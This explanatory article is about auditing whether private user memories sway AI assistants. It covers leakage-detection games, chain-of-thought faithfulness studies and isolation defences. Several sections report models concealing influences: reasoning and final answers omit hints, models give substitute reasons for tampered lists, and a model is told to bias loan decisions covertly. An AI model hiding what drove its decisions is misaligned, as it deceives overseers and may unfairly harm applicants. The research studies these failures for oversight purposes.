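Removing the 10 percent of training examples that pushed activations furthest from the private direction reduced GPT-4o mini's loss on the emotional conversations from 24.3 to 14.9 percent. Replacing half of the act-without-asking examples with ask-first ones reduced its loss in the office experiment from 98 to 65 percent. Neither method came close to restoring the original behavior.

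The study's six models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and include Llama 3 8B, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer models. Still, a lender that fine-tunes an assistant on its own customer support conversations can't assume the developer's privacy results still apply. Testing the version its customers will use need not be expensive, since Mireshghallah and colleagues put the cost of running their ten profiles at about $100 per model.

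## Influence that the answer does not reveal

Suppose a user asks an assistant how much to borrow for a car, and it recommends $8,000. It would have recommended $12,000 if its memory had not included the user's diabetes. The answer discusses income and monthly payments but never mentions health, so a model judge that checks it for signs of the illness will find none. The evidence is the difference between this answer and the one the assistant would have given without the diabetes in its memory.

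An auditor can see how the model would answer without the note by deleting it and asking again. But long answers vary from run to run, so it is hard to tell by eye which differences come from the note. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to find those differences, using a test they call the predicate inference game.

### The predicate inference game

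A predicate is a statement that is either true or false, here "the model's input includes this fact". The game has three steps:

1. A challenger prepares an input that may or may not include the fact, without telling the observer which.
2. The observer sends the model k ordinary requests and reads the answers.
3. The observer guesses whether the input includes the fact.

Before the game, the observer queries the same model with many inputs of the observer's own, some with the fact and some without, to learn how the answers vary. Let r₁ be the answer to request p₁, and so on, and let b be 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it is absent. The best guess, if both are equally likely beforehand, is the value of b that makes this product larger:

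P(r₁ | p₁, b) · P(r₂ | p₂, b) · … · P(r_k | p_k, b)

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for whole emails, so the observer trains a classifier, called the reader, to estimate which value of b fits better. The reader needs only the text of the answers, so black-box access to the model is enough.

The observer's score is the advantage:

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

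The true-positive rate is how often the observer says "present" when the fact is present, and the false-positive rate is how often the observer says "present" when the fact is absent. An observer who guesses at random or always says "present" scores 0, and one who is always right scores 1.

Differences too small to notice in one answer can add up. Suppose an assistant uses a bulleted list in 60 percent of its answers when its memory includes a note that the user has diabetes, and in 50 percent when it does not. A judge would find nothing to object to in these answers, even after reading 100 of them. An observer who sees one answer and guesses "diabetes" whenever it contains a list gets an advantage of 0.1. With 100 answers, the observer can guess "diabetes" if at least 56 contain lists. This identifies about 82 percent of the users with the note and wrongly flags 14 percent of the others,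 for an advantage of nearly 0.7.

### Reading memories from routine messages

To test this on user memories, Fairoze and colleagues took one invented user from CIMemories, a benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of the user's memories and had it write the benchmark's usual messages. They then trained a small language model to tell from a message whether each of 15 memories had been in the input. For comparison, they used DeepSeek-R1 as a text judge to look for memories that the message stated explicitly.

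| | Trained reader | Text judge |
|---|---|---|
| Says "present" when the memory is there | 63.8% | 8.2% |
| Says "present" when it is not | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| Advantage | 0.319 | 0.058 |
| Memories found at a false-positive rate of 2.4% | 14.0% | 8.2% |

The trained reader's advantage is more than five times the judge's, but much of the difference comes from the reader's higher false-positive rate. At the judge's false-positive rate, the reader found 14.0 percent of the memories that were present, compared with 8.2 percent for the judge.

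Its result for any one person is also weak evidence. Suppose it had the same error rates for 1,000 users, 100 of whom have a record of diabetes in their assistant's memory. It would flag about 64 of these 100 and 287 of the other 900, so only 18 percent of the people it flagged would have such a record. At the stricter setting, the share would be about 39 percent.

Some of the information the trained reader detected also appeared in the answer. In one email explaining changes in productivity to a performance review committee, Claude mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, and both the reader and the judge detected it. Only the reader detected a memory that the user had read two books about adoption, which the email never mentioned. The advantage of 0.319 combines both kinds of case, so it does not measure how much influence the answers did not reveal. It also comes from a single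 profile.

The traces were much stronger when models were told to keep a number secret. Fairoze and colleagues gave eight models this instruction, and all eight refused direct requests for the number. Trained readers then tried to recover it from the models' answers to harmless requests, such as one for a list of random numbers. In the best setup, they recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, they recovered 82 percent from Opus but did no better than chance on two other models.

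The proposed explanation is suppression. A model told to protect the number 42, for example, tends to leave 42 out of its "random" numbers. A particular two-digit number has only a 0.7 percent chance of being missing from 500 truly random ones, so its absence is evidence that the model is protecting it. Stronger instructions can therefore make a protected value easier to infer. A reader got 5 percent of Opus's digits right after a one-line instruction and 64 percent after a long formal policy, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing. Suppression depends on an instruction that singles out a value, so it does not obviously explain the memory results. A memory may instead influence which topics and details a model includes.

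### From a trace to a decision

The researchers selected the memories at random, so the user's other characteristics cannot explain why the messages varied with the memories. If a reader beats chance on new messages, that is good evidence that the output depends on the fact. With real users, the auditor would have to add or delete the fact to get the same assurance, because people with diabetes, for example, tend to have other health-related memories too, and a reader could succeed by detecting those.

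But the dependence may not affect any decision. A lender's model could write slightly longer letters to diabetic applicants while refusing the same people it would have refused anyway. An auditor who cares about refusals can play the game seeing only the decision. If the model refuses 30 percent of applications with the diabetes note and 22 percent of the same applications without it, the best possible advantage from one decision is 0.08, the gap between the two rates. This gap matters to applicants in a way that an advantage based on the wording of letters may not.

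Another approach looks only at the choices an assistant makes. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents UMPeek, a tool for an outsider who deals with someone's assistant but cannot see its memory. Suppose the outsider asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant suggests vegetarian places. UMPeek hypothesizes that the user is vegetarian and repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs. It then asks for something different, such as catering, again leaving the diet open. It keeps the hypothesis only if enough choices support it and none contradicts it. Across four benchmarks, UMPeek scored more than six times as high as the best of seven other methods at recovering what the assistants had retained about their users. Each claim it recovers is tied to a visible choice, so an auditor can see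 what the information affected. However, it misses any influence on wording alone.

A trace also doesn't show that the influence was inappropriate or harmed anyone. For example, a private running plan that rightly mentions blood sugar would be one of the easiest cases to detect. Fairoze and colleagues present their test as checking whether irrelevant information influenced the output, but the predicate checks only whether a memory was present. Fang and colleagues, who measured how user facts change a model's written reasoning, more carefully call such changes "auditable risk signals rather than direct evidence of harm".

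Failing to find a trace proves much less than finding one. The highest advantage any observer could reach is the total variation distance between the two sets of answers:

½ Σ |P(r | fact present) − P(r | fact absent)|, summed over every possible answer r

A particular reader's true advantage cannot exceed that of the best possible reader. An auditor using only the text judge would have reported an advantage of 0.058 for messages from which the trained reader got 0.319, and a better reader might get more. The choice of reader also mattered in another of the number experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a one-digit secret while answering real users' requests. A reader that counted digits in the answers identified the secret 16 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. A reader that used a numerical summary of each answer's content, with all the digits removed,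 identified it 61 percent of the time.

### Whether written reasoning fills the gap

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text listed everything that affected the answer, an auditor could search it for the illness instead of training a reader. To test whether it does, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was probably the cause, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

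Models trained to reason at length do better on this test than older ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that three such models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than models like GPT-4o. But *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that another 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed such cues only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 percent.

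Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available parameters, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a text hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and also varied with the hint.

| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
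|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The hint about an earlier conversation, which most resembles an assistant's memory, had the lowest acknowledgment rate. Accidental switches may explain part of this. Young also tried moving the target answer to the top of the list, which produced 186 switches, compared with 650 for this hint. If about 186 of those 650 switches were accidents and were not attributed to the hint in the reasoning, the rate for the rest would be about 50 percent, so half the real influences would still have gone unmentioned.

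These disclosure rates also depend heavily on how the answers are scored. Young's overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 percent under a different procedure that combined keyword matching with three model judges. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's main method gave 74.8 percent, nearly twice the rate in the earlier study, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Rates vary with both the scoring and the hints, so an auditor can't apply a disclosure rate from one study to a lender's model.

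The final answer reveals much less about the influence than the reasoning does. By a rough keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 percent of the time and their final answers 28.6 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An applicant who receives only the final answer would rarely learn about the influence, and an outside auditor may not either. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) left closed models out of *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* because the public cannot see those models' full reasoning.

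### Asking the model to report influences

One possible remedy is to ask models to disclose what influenced them. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of trials, but this rate is not comparable with Young's because it includes trials where the hint had no effect. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to report any hints raised the rate to 100 percent, but it also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points, and the models appeared to report hints in 68.2 percent of questions that contained none.

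That false-alarm rate may be an overestimate. Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so an answer that said it had found no hints could count as reporting one. Still, an instruction to look for health information could lead a model to mention health whether or not that information affected the decision.

Asking the model afterwards what influenced its answer is no more reliable. Hao and colleagues inserted a sentence into a model's own reasoning. In one example, the model was listing the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and they inserted an instruction to leave out Einstein, either for a plausible reason (pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). They then asked the model why Einstein was missing.

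| Model | Disclosed a plausible reason | Disclosed an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

When the models' answers did not disclose the inserted reason, they often gave another, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The rates probably understate disclosure because they seem to include lists that the tampering did not change. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every list they tampered with, but DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected item in 44 percent of the lists for which the inserted reason was plausible. Among the lists that changed, its disclosure rate could be as high as 63 percent. Even so, the results give an auditor little reason to trust a model's denial that it used information about someone's diabetes.

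### Complete reasoning that omits a cause

Written reasoning can look complete and still leave out an influence. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure "coverage", or whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored well on difficult benchmarks. This is reassuring for problems that a model can solve only by writing out many steps. It is less reassuring for a loan decision, because the same facts can often support either answer and a memory can change the decision without any extra steps.

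Arcuschin and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about religion. In one response, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, while in the other it said that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation could pass a test of coverage, and the influence of religion appears only when someone compares them.

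Reasoning can also mention information that had no effect. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5 percent of its responses before any test changes, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted a demographic fact and called it irrelevant. A mention therefore gives the auditor something to test, and changing the input shows whether the information affected the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method, which compares decisions on paired applications, by instructing a model to favor or disfavor certain applicants without saying so. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases they introduced this way.

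### Keeping the fact out of the input

Detection would be unnecessary if the model never received the fact. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a system that uses two language models. The first reads the user's stored data and selects what the task requires. The second sees only that selection and deals with third parties.

If the second model receives only X′, this arrangement guarantees that its output can depend on the protected information only through X′. This condition is called noninterference, and Benthall uses it for restrictions on origin. The guarantee holds for any model and against any reader, however skilled. An auditor can verify it from a log of what the model received, as long as the model can't get the data another way, such as through a search tool that reads the original files.

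But it doesn't cover what X′ itself reveals, so redundant encodings remain a problem. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) likewise finds that sensitive details are linked to one another and must be considered together. The filter can also create a new signal. If it replaces each medical memory with "health detail removed", the second model still receives the information that this user has something medical on file.

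An auditor can look for such leftovers by playing the game on the filtered input, training a reader to guess the diagnosis from X′ alone. If the model gets its information only through X′, no observer of its output can have a higher advantage than the best possible reader of X′. If the trained reader succeeds, the diagnosis can still be inferred from X′, and the auditor then has to test whether the model uses it. If the reader fails, that is again only weak evidence that the diagnosis has been removed.

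Isolation also removes information that would have helped. The filter has to decide what each task requires, and it can be wrong. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for assistants that operate a computer by reading its screen. A program on the user's device predicts how sensitive each on-screen item is and how necessary it is for the task, then removes items before anything reaches the remote model. Its training penalizes mistakes about necessity more heavily when the item is sensitive. In tests on real web pages, it substantially reduced the exposure of irrelevant sensitive information while keeping what the tasks required.

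*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) instead searches for the least personal information a request can contain while the answer stays useful. It finds that people could remove far more than they usually do. Removing information works when the sensitive details are incidental. When the memories themselves are useful, removing them can make the answers much worse, as with the similarity filter that Hannoon and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues similarly found that the defense that best prevented outsiders from inferring a user's information also made the assistant worse at personalized tasks.

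A less drastic option is to let the model receive the fact but limit how much it can affect the output. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes differential privacy, a formal guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the probabilities of a system's outputs. In its basic form, no output's probability can change by more than a factor of e^ε. If the record is a single memory, an observer's advantage is then at most

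(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

With ε = 0.1 per answer, the limit is 0.05 for one answer and 0.46 after ten, because the values of ε add up over repeated answers. The guarantee would rule out even traces that no existing reader can find. But if an assistant's answers barely change when a memory is deleted, the assistant is barely using that memory. The guarantee therefore suits facts that should not affect the answers, and would defeat the purpose of storing other facts.

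Isolation is therefore easier for a lender than for a general assistant. A lender makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so it can choose in advance which fields its model receives and exclude pharmacy records entirely. An assistant's filter has to select information separately for each request. It may have to include the memory of a user's diabetes when the user asks for a running plan, but withhold it when the same user asks for a loan letter.
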